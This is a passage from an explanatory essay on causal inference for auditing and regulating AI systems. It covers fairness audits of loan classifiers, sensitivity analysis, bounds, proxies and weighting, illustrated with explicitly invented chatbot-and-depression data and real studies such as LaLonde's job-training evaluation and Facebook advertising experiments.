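The proposal by Kareem and Çeliktaş for high-risk systems, such as those that decide on loans, deals with a different danger. A company accused of gender discrimination can look at its data and then draw a diagram in which education or family status explains the gap. Under the proposal, the company publishes its diagram before deployment with a short code computed from the file, and any change to the file would change the code. Every decision record carries the code, and a log that accepts only additions stores a fingerprint of each record. The company can publish a new version later, but it cannot pass it off as the original.

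The auditors' measure, the causal harm rate, compares the system's decision D for each applicant i when gender has one value, a, with the decision when it has the other, b. Variables on the routes that the diagram marks as permissible keep their recorded values. With N applicants:

harm rate = (1/N) × number of applicants i for whom D(i, a) ≠ D(i, b)

Kareem and Çeliktaş tested the measure on 10,000 synthetic loan applicants, whose overall characteristics matched published summaries from the Palestine Monetary Authority. They built four versions of the data and trained a classifier on each.

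| Version of the synthetic data | Harm rate | Men approved | Women approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.012 | 32.1% | 25.5% |
| Gender acts through debt ratio and credit score | 0.000 | 32.1% | 25.5% |
| Gender lowers approval directly | 0.430 | 45.0% | 16.3% |
| Being over 55 lowers approval | 0.386 | 30.6% | 20.9% |

The second row depends on the diagram's label for the routes through debt ratio and credit score. They are marked as permissible, so the harm rate excludes them. A stricter measure that counts every route from gender to the decision gives 0.06, which is above the compliance threshold of 0.05. A lender could therefore pass by persuading the regulator to accept those routes as permissible, without changing any decisions.

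The last row gives a harm rate of 0.386 for gender, which is puzzling and which the paper does not explain. In the equations that generate the data, gender does not influence age, so it cannot affect the decision through age. By the paper's definition, the harm rate for gender should therefore be close to zero.

When Kareem and Çeliktaş omitted the direct arrow from gender to approval, the measured rate fell from 0.430 to 0.012. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the calculation sends the change in gender only along impermissible arrows, and the diagram no longer had any. Adding a false arrow instead raised the rate only slightly, to 0.445. A company that wants a low rate therefore has more reason to leave arrows out than to add them.

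An auditor could have caught the omission with an independence test. A diagram without the direct arrow implies that men and women of the same age, debt ratio and credit score are equally likely to get a loan. In the discriminatory data they are not equally likely, and the data include every variable needed for the test. The paper does not report such a test, and recommends careful modelling and expert verification. An error in a chatbot provider's diagram could be harder to catch, because it may involve an unrecorded cause or a reversed arrow.

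Kareem and Çeliktaş also test whether their result would survive a hidden confounder. They add an artificial one at four strengths, from 0 to 1.5 on the paper's scale, refit the model each time and recompute the harm rate. At the greatest strength, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is about 0.21, still well above the threshold. They ran this check with the correct diagram, so it shows that a true finding of discrimination can withstand some confounding, but not whether the check would expose a false result of 0.012 from a diagram with a missing arrow.

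Two experts independently proposed the arrows into the lending decision. Their agreement was 0.81 on which arrows existed and 0.74 on which were permissible, where 1 is perfect agreement. However, experts with the same training can share a mistake, and for real data there is no known correct diagram to compare theirs with. The paper reports a harm rate of 0.204 for a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records, using a diagram with a direct arrow from sex to the decision. If that diagram is wrong, the harm rate could be wrong too.

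Publishing the diagram in advance would still help with chatbots, because a provider could not wait for the results and then choose a diagram that made its chatbot look harmless. But even before the results, the provider has a reason to prefer some diagrams, and in the invented example it would choose the one in which distress causes use. A regulator could ask an independent group to draw a rival diagram and require the provider to report the effect under both. The regulator could also require the provider to survey new users about their distress on the day they open an account. This is easy to arrange before launch, but it cannot be done later for people who have already joined.

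## What can be said when a confounder is unmeasured

Without its distress column, the invented table shows only that 440 of 2,800 heavy users and 560 of 7,200 light users had a depressive episode. These numbers do not identify the effect, since Models A and B both produce them. But a regulator can use them to calculate how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain the gap, and how large the effect could be at most. With a few more columns, the regulator may also be able to detect a hidden cause.

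### How strong the hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis of this kind grew out of the dispute over smoking. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, the statistician Ronald Fisher granted that the early surveys justified further investigation, but complained that researchers had since mostly repeated the same kind of observation. He suggested that a gene might both incline people to smoke and cause lung cancer, a possibility that more surveys of smokers could not have settled. Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues replied in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959) that the excess risk among smokers was too large for such an explanation.

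Their argument starts from a large study in which smokers had 10.73 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Suppose smoking is harmless and a gene is responsible. If only carriers got lung cancer, the risk ratio would equal the share of smokers who carry the gene divided by the share of non-smokers who do. Any cancers among non-carriers would lower the risk ratio, so the gene must be at least 10.73 times as common among smokers. It must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least 10.73, because even if every smoker carried it and no non-smoker did, the risk ratio between smokers and non-smokers could not exceed the ratio between carriers and non-carriers. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, calls the paper a "deathblow" to Fisher's hypothesis.

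Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, showed that the hidden cause has to be stronger still. In the chatbot example, let a be the number of times more common the hidden cause is among heavy users than among light users, and let b be the number of times it multiplies the risk of an episode among people with the same level of use. The hidden cause can then inflate the risk ratio by at most:

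B = a × b / (a + b − 1)

The formula also covers a hidden cause with many levels, or several hidden causes together, if a and b are the largest ratios between any of the levels. It still holds if the hidden cause affects heavy and light users differently. In the smoking study, a gene with both ratios at 10.73 could inflate the risk ratio by a factor of at most 5.63, leaving smokers with at least 1.91 times the risk of nonsmokers. A gene with two equal ratios would need both to reach 20.95 to explain the whole association.

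VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turned this into a single number for routine reporting, the E-value. It is the value that a and b must both reach, if they are equal, to explain away a risk ratio RR:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The crude risk ratio in the invented table is 2.02, so its E-value is 3.46. In the full table, distress is 3.86 times as common among heavy users (43% against 11%) and multiplies the risk of an episode by 6 (30% against 5%). Both ratios exceed 3.46, and B is 2.61, which is more than the crude risk ratio. A regulator without the distress column who knew from other research roughly how strongly distress was associated with heavy use and with episodes would have to accept that it might explain the whole gap.

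The word "might" is necessary because the same two ratios can produce very different amounts of bias. If the hidden trait were present in 1% of light users and 3.86% of heavy users, and still multiplied the risk by 6, it would inflate the risk ratio by a factor of only 1.14. A confounder needs at least one ratio at or above the E-value to explain the result, but even having both above it may not be enough, because the E-value does not account for how common the confounder is.

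More records would barely raise the E-value. If the 10,000 adults are a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 1.80 to 2.27, and the E-value for its lower end is 3.0. A provider with a hundred million users could raise that E-value to 3.46 at most. VanderWeele and Ding give a medical example of how statistical significance differs from robustness to confounding. The link between breastfeeding and less childhood leukaemia had a p-value below 0.001 but an E-value of only 1.8, while the link with less ovarian cancer had a higher p-value (0.006) and an E-value of 3.4.

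The meaning of an E-value also depends on what the analyst has already adjusted for, since the hidden cause must have that strength after the adjustment. The same E-value is more impressive in a study that adjusted for income, education and earlier illness than in one that adjusted only for age. The calculation should start from a risk ratio. An analyst who mistakenly used the odds ratio from the invented table, 2.21, would report an E-value of 3.85 instead of 3.46.

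A low E-value means that the evidence of harm is weak, but a provider cannot use it as evidence that there is no harm. The formula can also test a claim of safety. Suppose a provider's study finds a risk ratio of exactly 1 and the regulator fears that the true ratio is 1.5. To hide that much harm, an unmeasured confounder that made heavy users look healthier than they are would need risk ratios of about 2.4 with both heavy use and the harm, or one smaller and one larger.

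Ding and VanderWeele's formula also gives a minimum harm when outside knowledge limits how strong the hidden cause can be. If the regulator could establish that neither ratio exceeds 2, B would be 1.33. Had the heavy users been light users, their risk would then have been at most 7.8% × 1.33, or 10.4%, so at least 150 of their 440 episodes would have been preventable. The formula itself assumes nothing about the hidden cause, but this minimum depends on the limits being correct. In the invented population, distress exceeds both limits, so the conclusion would be false.

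### The same check in a regression

Many studies of usage data report regression coefficients instead of risk ratios. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure a hidden cause by the share of variation it explains. Let R_x be its share of the variation in use, and R_y its share of the variation in episodes that use leaves unexplained. If the study adjusts for recorded variables, both shares refer to what those variables leave over. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, a guide to the software for the method, give the size of the resulting bias:

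bias = √(R_y × R_x / (1 − R_x)) × s_y / s_x

Here s_x is the standard deviation of use, and s_y is the standard deviation of episodes after accounting for use. In the invented table, distress explains 12.7% of the variation in use and 9.8% of the remaining variation in episodes, and s_y / s_x is 0.663. The bias is 7.9 percentage points, which equals the crude gap.

An analyst without the distress column can report two summary figures. One is the robustness value, the share of the variation in both use and episodes that the hidden cause would have to explain to bring the estimate to zero. For the invented table it is 11.3%. Distress explains more than that share of use and less than that share of episodes, yet it removes the whole estimate, so a critic need not find a cause that exceeds 11.3% for both. The other figure covers the extreme case in which the hidden cause explains all the remaining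 variation in episodes. It would then need to explain only 1.4% of the variation in use to bring the estimate to zero.

Cinelli and Hazlett decline to set a threshold for judging whether 11.3% is large. They write that even 15% would be hard to call good news in a poorly controlled study where nobody understands what leads people to the treatment. Most studies of chatbot use fit that description.

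### Comparing hidden causes with recorded ones

Researchers often measure how strong the recorded variables are and argue that nothing hidden is likely to be stronger. Cinelli and Hazlett do this for a study of whether people injured in attacks on villages in Darfur became more or less willing to make peace. They use gender as the benchmark, and the comparison is persuasive because of what is known about the attacks. The attackers knew almost nothing about individual villagers but singled out women for sexual violence. A hidden cause as strong as gender would reduce the estimate to 77% of its original size. One three times as strong would reduce it to 32%, and the result would no longer be statistically significant.

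A chatbot provider's records may not contain a suitable variable for this comparison. The strongest variable in the invented logs might be the type of phone, with ratios of 1.5 for both use and episodes. A hidden cause of that strength could reduce the risk ratio only from 2.02 to 1.80, so the finding of harm would look secure. But distress, with ratios of 3.86 and 6, is a much stronger confounder than the type of phone.

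*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) compares recorded variables that a software company can use as benchmarks for an unmeasured confounder, such as total device use, browsers, manufacturers and regions. For general performance, the strongest was total device use, which scored 0.023 for its link with the outcome and 0.013 for its link with the treatment, where zero means no link. These scores show that the recorded variables matter little, but hidden ones could still matter more.

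*Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) argues that, in general, such comparisons put no limit on the actual confounder unless the researcher adds a strong assumption, roughly that the hidden variable is interchangeable with the recorded ones. That assumption is often implausible in usage data because companies log what their software can detect, so the missing variables are likely to differ from the recorded ones. Cinelli and Hazlett add that using weak variables for the comparison makes a result look more robust, which gives a researcher who wants that conclusion a reason to choose them.

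The comparison can go wrong even if the hidden cause is just like a recorded one. Cinelli and Hazlett simulated a treatment with no effect and two equally strong causes, one recorded and one hidden. The usual informal comparison implied that adjusting for a hidden cause like the recorded one would reduce the estimate from 0.5 to 0.31, when it would actually reduce it to zero. The error arises because the treatment is a collider between the two causes, so holding it fixed links them and distorts the measured strength of the recorded one. Their method corrects for this.

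Economists often use a different measure, which compares selection on hidden variables with selection on recorded ones, and they take a value of 1 to mean that the two are equal. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) finds that 1 is usually the wrong benchmark. In one of Cinelli and Hazlett's examples, the measure equals 1 although the hidden cause explains only a quarter as much variation as the recorded one. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous* (2022) warns that the measure is particularly unreliable when hidden and recorded causes are correlated, as distress and poor sleep would be.

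Researchers can better judge an E-value by comparing it with findings from studies that did measure the missing confounder. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* recommends this comparison and says researchers should name the confounders they have in mind. For chatbots, they would look up how strongly distress predicts depressive episodes in health surveys, a figure that does not depend on any provider's logs.

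### The range the data allow

The regulator can also calculate the range of possible effects without assuming anything about the hidden cause. It knows that 440 heavy users had an episode, but not how many of the 7,200 light users would have had one if they had used the chatbot heavily. That number could be anywhere from 0 to 7,200, so if everyone had used it heavily, between 440 and 7,640 people would have had an episode. By the same reasoning, if everyone had used it lightly, between 560 and 3,360 would have had one. The effect of heavy use therefore lies between −29.2 and +70.8 percentage points.

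That range is 100 points wide and includes zero, as it would for any such table, so we need assumptions to narrow it or to establish the direction of the effect.

| Assumption (invented data) | Effect of heavy use, in points | Episodes prevented if the 2,800 heavy users became light users |
|---|---|---|
| None | −29.2 to +70.8 | −2,360 to 440 |
| Heavy use never prevents an episode | 0 to +70.8 | 0 to 440 |
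| Heavy users are at least as prone to episodes at any level of use | −29.2 to +7.9 | −2,360 to 222 |
| Both | 0 to +7.9 | 0 to 222 |

Both are monotonicity assumptions, which fix a direction but not a size. If heavy use never prevents an episode, the 560 light users who had one would also have had one as heavy users. There would then be at least 1,000 episodes if everyone were a heavy user and at most 1,000 if everyone were a light user, so the effect cannot be negative.

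The second assumption is that heavy users are at least as prone to episodes as light users. If so, light users made to use the chatbot heavily would have a risk of at most 15.7%, and heavy users made to cut back would have a risk of at least 7.8%. Heavy use then raises risk on average by at most the crude gap of 7.9 points. Models A and B satisfy both assumptions and are at opposite ends of the final range, so these two assumptions cannot narrow it further.

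A provider would reasonably dispute the first assumption, since some people may avoid an episode because a chatbot talked them through a bad night or persuaded them to see a doctor. The assumption need not hold for every individual. The lower bound is still zero if heavy use does not reduce the average risk among either heavy or light users. But even this weaker version assumes the answer to half of the regulator's question. The zero in the table comes from the assumption, so no data could have made it lower.

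The chatbot's critics are more likely to dispute the second assumption, because it puts an upper limit on the harm. Surveys in which frequent users report more symptoms support it if the symptoms came before the heavy use. The assumption would fail if most heavy users were, say, healthy programmers who used the chatbot for work. The harm from heavy use could then be larger than the crude gap.

If both assumptions hold, heavy users must have at least as high an observed risk as light users, so a table showing a lower risk for heavy users would prove at least one assumption false. The invented table passes this test, but it would also pass if only one assumption were true.

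The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) extends such bounds into a sensitivity analysis based on the risks that each group would have at each level of treatment. Suppose heavy users would be k times as likely as light users to have episodes at the same level of use, whether heavy or light. If k is 1, the effect is the crude difference of 7.9 points. It falls to 3.1 points if k is 1.5 and to zero if k is 2.02. If k is 0.8, meaning that heavy users are the healthier group, the effect is 11.2 points. A provider and a critic could each state which k they believe, and a third party could look for evidence about it.

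Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, developed bounds of this kind in *Nonparametric bounds on treatment effects* (1990) and has argued ever since that researchers should report ranges. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe, a trade-off he calls the law of decreasing credibility. A single number hides this trade-off, whereas a list of ranges, each with the assumption that produced it, lets readers stop at the last assumption they accept. In the invented case, people who disagree about whether chatbots ever help can still agree that heavy use adds at most 7.9 points, if they accept the assumption about who becomes a heavy user. A range from 0 to 222 episodes does not tell anyone what to do, which is the usual complaint, but choosing one number from it would not add any information about the harm.

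### What a random invitation adds

If the random invitation from the earlier example affects episodes only through use, it can narrow the range without any assumption about who is more prone to them. Researchers call such a variable an instrument. The invitation raised the share of heavy users from 14% to 28%, and 10% of both the invited and the uninvited had an episode.

In the 1990s, Alexander Balke and Pearl worked out exactly how much this kind of instrument can establish. Whether invited or not, a person might always use the chatbot heavily or always lightly. Others would use it heavily only if invited, or only if not invited. Each person would also have an episode at either level of use, at neither, only under heavy use, or only under light use. Combining these possibilities gives 16 types of people. The records limit how common each type can be, and linear programming, a standard optimisation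 method, finds the mixtures of types that fit the records and have the largest and smallest effects. If no mixture fits, the invitation was not a valid instrument.

For the invented data, the effect lies between −17.4 and +68.6 points. This range is 86 points wide rather than 100 because the invitation raised heavy use by 14 points. A more persuasive invitation would narrow it further. If everyone invited became a heavy user and nobody else did, the range would shrink to a single number, because the invitation would then amount to a randomised trial of heavy use.

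If we also assume monotonicity, meaning that the invitation never put anyone off heavy use, we can calculate an exact average effect for some people. Under this assumption, the invitation changed the behaviour of 14% of the population, and the average effect of heavy use on them is zero, because episodes were equally common in the invited and uninvited groups. This 14% excludes people who would use the chatbot heavily without an invitation, who may be the people a regulator worries about most.

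### Bounds for AI systems that nobody has tried

Trials and usage data share a problem, which is that companies replace the system before the evidence is in. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use bounds to work out what can be learned from a randomised trial of one AI decision aid about its untested successor. Their example is a program that suggests diagnoses to radiologists. They run the new program on the patients from the old trial, so they know what it would have suggested but not how those patients would have fared.

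Two monotonicity assumptions connect the suggestions with the patients' health. The first is that a correct suggestion never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. The second is that doctors rely more on a program that performs better, which helps patients when the program is right and hurts them when it is wrong. An optional third assumption is that the program's general performance makes no difference when it makes a neutral suggestion, such as deferring to the doctor. For each patient, the method uses a result from the old trial that one of these assumptions makes relevant. If there is none, it uses the best and worst possible outcomes.

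Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on an experiment in which judges saw risk scores before making bail decisions. The system in the simulated trial flagged 28.1% of defendants, and the new version flagged 80.2%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method put the average outcome under the new version between 0.430 and 0.761, and the true value was 0.726. An earlier method without the assumption about correct suggestions gave a range more than twice as wide. The new method can also use records from before any AI system was introduced, though the range widens as the system flags more people.

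Each assumption comes with a test. The first would be false if patients did better with a program that was wrong about them than with one that was right. Zhang and colleagues point out that an assumption that passes for one program may still fail for the next. The method is also harder to apply to chatbots, because for each case it needs a correct answer that the program cannot influence, and a conversation with a distressed person rarely has one.

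Even when the average effect is known exactly, the number of people harmed can remain uncertain. In *Same Predictions, Different Harms*, Qi and Xiong (2026) study simulators of patients' health and ask what share of patients would have a bad outcome under one treatment but not under the other. In one example, two models make identical predictions for each treatment, yet the share harmed by switching treatments is zero in one model and a third in the other.

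The same applies to the original invented example, where the risk is 10% at both levels of use. The average effect of zero could mean that chatbots affect nobody, or that 1,000 of the 10,000 adults would have an episode only as heavy users and another 1,000 only as light users. If heavy use never prevents an episode, an assumption the provider would dispute, then the second possibility is ruled out and the average effect equals the share of people harmed, so an average of zero would mean that nobody was harmed.

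### Variables that use cannot affect

A negative control is a comparison where the true effect is known to be zero. Suppose the regulator obtains records of who had a prescription for sleeping pills in the year before they first opened the chatbot. Chatbot use cannot have affected those prescriptions. In the invented population, 40% of distressed people and 10% of the others had one. Without the distress column, the regulator sees only that 22.9% of future heavy users and 13.3% of future light users had a prescription, so something other than the chatbot made the groups different before they began using it.

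The comparison of mothers' and fathers' smoking in the birth weight study was a similar check, but it used an exposure that should matter little instead of an outcome. Tjandra and colleagues recommend this kind of check, with a treatment that experts know has no effect. They also suggest inventing an artificial treatment and confirming that the analysis shows no effect from it. This second check can expose a faulty statistical model, but an artificial treatment assigned at random would be unrelated to distress, so the check could not reveal that distress was missing from the analysis.

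A difference between groups in a negative control suggests confounding, but finding no difference is weaker evidence against it. Had the regulator looked at prescriptions for hay fever, it might have found no difference even if distress was confounding the main comparison, because distress does not cause hay fever. The control has to share the hidden causes of the outcome, and judging whether it does means reasoning about variables that nobody recorded.

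The size of the gap in past prescriptions doesn't show how much to correct either. Past prescriptions differ by 9.5 points between heavy and light users, and episodes differ by 7.9. Subtracting the prescription gap from the episode gap suggests that heavy use lowers the risk by 1.6 points. Dividing the risk ratio for episodes by the one for prescriptions gives 1.18, which suggests that heavy use raises the risk by 18%. Both corrections are wrong, since the true effect is zero. The first assumes that distress biases both differences by the same number of points, and the second assumes that it biases both risk ratios by the same factor.

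### Correcting with two imperfect proxies

Proximal inference replaces that guess with a second proxy for the hidden cause. The outcome-side proxy, like the past prescriptions, must be unaffected by use. The treatment-side proxy may influence use but must not influence episodes in any other way. Suppose an advertiser used people's browsing to target an advert for mental health apps, which reached 50% of distressed people and 20% of the others, and that the advert had no effect on anyone's mood.

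| Invented data | People | Past prescription | Depressive episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy use, saw the advert | 920 | 29.6% | 21.3% |
| Heavy use, no advert | 1,880 | 19.6% | 13.0% |
| Light use, saw the advert | 1,680 | 17.1% | 11.0% |
| Light use, no advert | 5,520 | 12.2% | 6.8% |

Among heavy users, those who saw the advert had 10.0 points more prescriptions and 8.3 points more episodes. The advert caused neither difference, so both must reflect distress. A difference in distress that raises prescriptions by 1 point therefore raises episodes by 0.83 points. In the whole population, 16% had a prescription, compared with 29.6% of heavy users who saw the advert. Adjusting that group's rate to 16% lowers its estimated risk of an episode by 11.3 points, to 10%. The same steps for light users also give 10%, so the estimated effect is zero, which is correct. Nobody had to record distress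 or know how accurately either proxy reflects it. The advert replaces the separate study of error rates that the questionnaire method described earlier needed.

In general, write w for the outcome-side proxy and v for the treatment-side proxy. The analyst looks for a function h(w,x) that satisfies this equation for every v and x:

P(y|v,x) = sum over w of h(w,x) × P(w|v,x)

The effect then follows from averaging h over the whole population:

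P(y|do(x)) = sum over w of h(w,x) × P(w)

The correction no longer assumes that there is no hidden confounding, but it makes other assumptions. The advert must not affect prescriptions, and it must affect episodes only through use. Distress must be the only hidden cause that matters, or the proxies must between them reflect all the others. Two yes-or-no proxies can stand in for one yes-or-no cause, but they cannot separate distress from loneliness and unemployment. If loneliness or unemployment also affected both use and episodes, and neither proxy reflected it, the correction would miss it. The missing arrows now concern prescriptions and adverts, which may be easier to judge than the causes of depression, but the table cannot confirm that those arrows are absent.

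Small violations can matter a great deal. Suppose the advert upset people and added two percentage points to the risk of depression for everyone who saw it. The same calculation would then give a risk of 9.3% under heavy use and 11.5% under light use, so a harmless chatbot would seem to prevent depression.

*Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) uses data from an earlier study of protest to compare how sensitive different methods are to violations of their assumptions. On its scale, the assumptions behind ordinary adjustment had to fail by 0.331 to account for the result, compared with 0.017 for an instrumental variable and 0.011 for proximal inference. The ranking could differ in other data, and a fragile assumption may still be true. But a regulator who receives a proximal estimate from a provider has reason to ask for this calculation and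 to find out who chose the proxies.

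## What randomisation adds, and how adjusted estimates compare with experiments

If a provider's records included every common cause of chatbot use and depressive episodes, the back-door formula would give the right effect from unlimited data, and nobody would need an E-value or a proxy. Aronow and colleagues argue that a randomised trial would still have an advantage, because real data are limited and whoever runs a trial knows each person's probability of receiving the treatment.

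### A recorded confounder that defeats every sample

Their argument rests on results that James Robins and Ya'acov Ritov published in 1997. In an invented example of the difficulty, heavy use has no effect on anyone. Every adult has a distress score between 0 and 1, recorded to many decimal places, and this score is the only confounder. The scores fall into a million narrow bands. In half of the bands, scattered without any pattern, people have an 80% chance of heavy use and a 30% risk of an episode. In the other half, they have a 20% chance and a 10% risk.

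The diagram is correct, the confounder is in the data, and everyone has a reasonable chance of either level of use. But a sample of 10,000 has only one person for every hundred slivers, so hardly anyone shares a sliver. The analyst therefore cannot compare heavy and light users with the same score. Comparing people with similar scores doesn't help, because the next sliver may be of either kind. The analyst is left with the crude comparison, in which 26% of heavy users and 14% of light users have an episode.

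In a second hypothetical world, everyone has a 50% chance of heavy use, and heavy use raises the risk from 14% to 26%. As long as no two people share a sliver, nobody could tell this world's data from the first world's. So any method that correctly gives zero in the first world will also tend to give zero in the second, where the true effect is 12 percentage points.

A sample of 100 million would settle the matter, with about a hundred people in each sliver. But a world with ten billion slivers would defeat that sample in the same way. An estimator is consistent if, in each possible world, its error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if, for any margin of error m, this holds for all the possible worlds at once:

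largest value, over all worlds, of P(|estimate − effect| > m) → 0 as the sample grows

Robins and Ritov proved that if at least one confounder is continuous, no estimator has this second property without further assumptions.

### Weighting by known probabilities

The difficulty disappears if somebody knows the probabilities, however wildly they vary. Suppose a researcher had assigned use in the first world by lottery, with the same 80% and 20% chances, and had written down each person's chance. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides each person's outcome by the probability of the treatment they received:

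effect = (1/n) × sum over people of [x × y / e − (1 − x) × y / (1 − e)]

Here x is 1 for a heavy user and 0 for a light user, y is 1 for a person who had an episode and 0 otherwise, and e is the person's recorded chance of heavy use.

| Invented data, 10,000 people | People | Episodes | Chance of this level of use | Episodes divided by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of heavy use, heavy | 4,000 | 1,200 | 0.8 | 1,500 |
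| 80% chance of heavy use, light | 1,000 | 300 | 0.2 | 1,500 |
| 20% chance of heavy use, heavy | 1,000 | 100 | 0.2 | 500 |
| 20% chance of heavy use, light | 4,000 | 400 | 0.8 | 500 |

The weighted episodes add up to 2,000 for heavy use and 2,000 for light use, or 20% of the population each, so the estimated effect is zero. The calculation doesn't use the distress scores. Someone with a 20% chance of heavy use appears among the heavy users one time in five, so they are counted five times when they do.

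With 10,000 people and chances of treatment between 20% and 80%, the standard error of this estimate is at most 2.5 percentage points, however many slivers the pattern has. Quadrupling the sample halves that limit. The limit rises as the chances approach 0% or 100%, because a person with a 1% chance of the treatment they received counts a hundred times. Researchers can still use the distress scores to make a trial more precise. Aronow and colleagues point out that a machine-learning model can do this without biasing the result, even if the model is poor, because the known probabilities correct its errors.

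Aronow and colleagues simulated an extreme case. They divided the range of a variable into 100 times as many bins as there were people in the sample, and let the probability of treatment change from bin to bin. Most bins therefore stayed empty however large the sample was. Estimators that used the true probabilities became more accurate as the sample grew, but other estimators had almost no data from which to learn those probabilities.

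The idea is older than the theorem. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) connects the example to the foundations of survey sampling, where survey designers know each household's chance of selection because they set it.

### Whether trials deserve a pedestal

Pearl has written that trials should not be "put on a pedestal" or treated as the gold standard of causal analysis. In his framework, random assignment is one of several ways to identify an effect, and if a diagram shows that adjusting for distress would also identify it, the two designs are equally good. Aronow and colleagues accept this for identification but disagree when it comes to estimating the effect from a finite sample. To isolate that point, they grant that the observational study has no unmeasured confounders, even though the risk of them is usually the main reason for preferring a trial.

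Further assumptions can restore the guarantee to observational studies. One is smoothness: risks and chances of use change only gradually with the score. An analyst could then sort 10,000 people into a hundred bands of similar scores and compare heavy and light users within each band. Another is sparsity: only a few of the many recorded variables matter, so the analyst can find those few and adjust for them. Both assumptions are often reasonable, but neither can be fully tested. In the invented example, data from the jagged first world look just like data from the smooth second one.

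The twenty yes-or-no variables mentioned earlier produce about a million groups, and the chance of heavy use could vary irregularly among them because a cause may matter only in combination with others. Such irregularity may seem unlikely along a single scale of distress, where the chance would have to jump up and down a million times. Dimmery and Munger (2025), in *Enough?*, call the statistical argument "unimpeachable" but ask how often such complexity occurs. Aronow and colleagues say that in their experience, the probabilities that arise outside trials often depend on complex interactions among many variables. Dimmery and Munger reply that this is an intuition about an empirical question, and that researchers should collect evidence on it. Comparisons between trials and adjusted estimates provide some of that evidence.

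### Probabilities that a company could save

Many online systems already randomise what each user receives. A company may show a new feature to a random 5% of users, or let an algorithm choose between two messages with probabilities that depend on what the user did earlier. Aronow and colleagues advise the operators of these systems to record those probabilities, so that analysts do not need to reconstruct a complicated algorithm from its results.

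Break reminders are a good candidate for randomisation. OpenAI gave a figure for teenagers who stopped chatting after a reminder, but didn't compare them with a similar group who saw none. If the system showed reminders with a probability that rose with the length of the chat, and saved that probability, researchers could use the Horvitz–Thompson formula to estimate how reminders affect how soon people stop. They could also link the same logs to health records to estimate the effect on depressive episodes. Positivity still has to hold, so the probability of a reminder must stay below one even in long chats.

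Dimmery, who used to work at Meta, and Munger doubt that outsiders could do much with the probabilities alone. They imagine a file showing that a setting called XUserThreshold03 had a 20% chance of applying to each of a million user IDs, none of which the researcher can link to a person. A definition of the setting might be more useful than the probability. Engineers also often add rules that override the algorithm's choice, so the saved probability may not be the one that applied. A regulator that asks for these logs should therefore also ask what each treatment was, what users actually saw and how to match users to their outcomes.

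A company can log the chance that it showed someone a reminder, but not the chance that someone would become a heavy user, because people decide that for themselves. To estimate the effect of heavy use, researchers can use a randomly assigned feature only as an instrument, like the random invitation described earlier.

### Job training with a borrowed comparison group

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde used an experiment to test the statistical methods then in use. The National Supported Work programme offered up to a year of training to people with very poor job prospects, including former offenders and former drug addicts. Its evaluators randomly assigned about half of the participants in the study to a control group. LaLonde kept the trained group but replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, as an evaluator without an experiment would have had to.

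Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, revisit the study and its data. In the experiment, training raised men's earnings in 1978 by $886 and women's by $851. Estimates that used comparison groups from surveys varied widely and were often large and negative. The men in the surveys had earned about $14,000 or $19,000 in 1975, depending on the survey, compared with $3,000 for the men in the experiment. Tests of how well each model fitted the data were little help in choosing a model whose estimate was close to the experimental one.

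In 1999 Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reported much better results. They used a subset of the men for whom an extra year of earlier earnings was available, and discarded the people in the surveys who did not resemble the trainees. Their estimates came close to the experimental effect for that subset, $1,794. When Imbens and Xu tried a range of modern methods on the same men, every estimate based on the first survey was positive and several were close to the benchmark. The unadjusted estimate from that survey was −$8,497. With the second survey, the estimates ran from $4 to $2,420. Restricting this second comparison to men with similar counterparts brought the estimates closer together, but they were all negative, while the experimental estimate for the restricted group was $306. The samples were too small to rule out chance as the cause of that difference.

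Imbens and Xu then applied a negative control by estimating the effect of training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. With the survey comparisons, every method found a large negative effect. The good match for the first survey was therefore probably partly luck, and Imbens and Xu warn that it may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence". The estimates for particular kinds of men support this. Although the averages nearly agreed, these estimates ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the survey and from −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment.

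Agreement between statistical methods is weak evidence for a regulator, because the methods can all omit the same confounder. If a provider reports that five techniques give the same effect of chatbot use, it has shown only that they compute the same adjusted difference.

### Five thousand variables on each Facebook user

LaLonde had about a dozen facts about each person, and a technology company has far more. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) tested whether the extra data helps, using 663 advertising experiments that ran on Facebook in the United States between November 2019 and March 2020. The median experiment lasted 30 days and covered about 7.3 million users.

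Each experiment withheld an advertiser's campaign from a random control group, which the researchers used to measure the true effect on the people who saw an ad. They then tried to recover the same effect without the control group, by comparing users in the other group who saw the ad with those who could have seen it but did not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 variables, including age, interests, earlier dealings with the advertiser and Facebook's predictions of how each user would respond.

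They used two methods, propensity score matching and double machine learning. Double machine learning uses one model to predict who sees the ad and another to predict who responds, and combines them so that small errors in either have little effect on the estimate. The table gives the median lift, where lift is the percentage increase in responses that the ad caused.

| Type of response | Experiments | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
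|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

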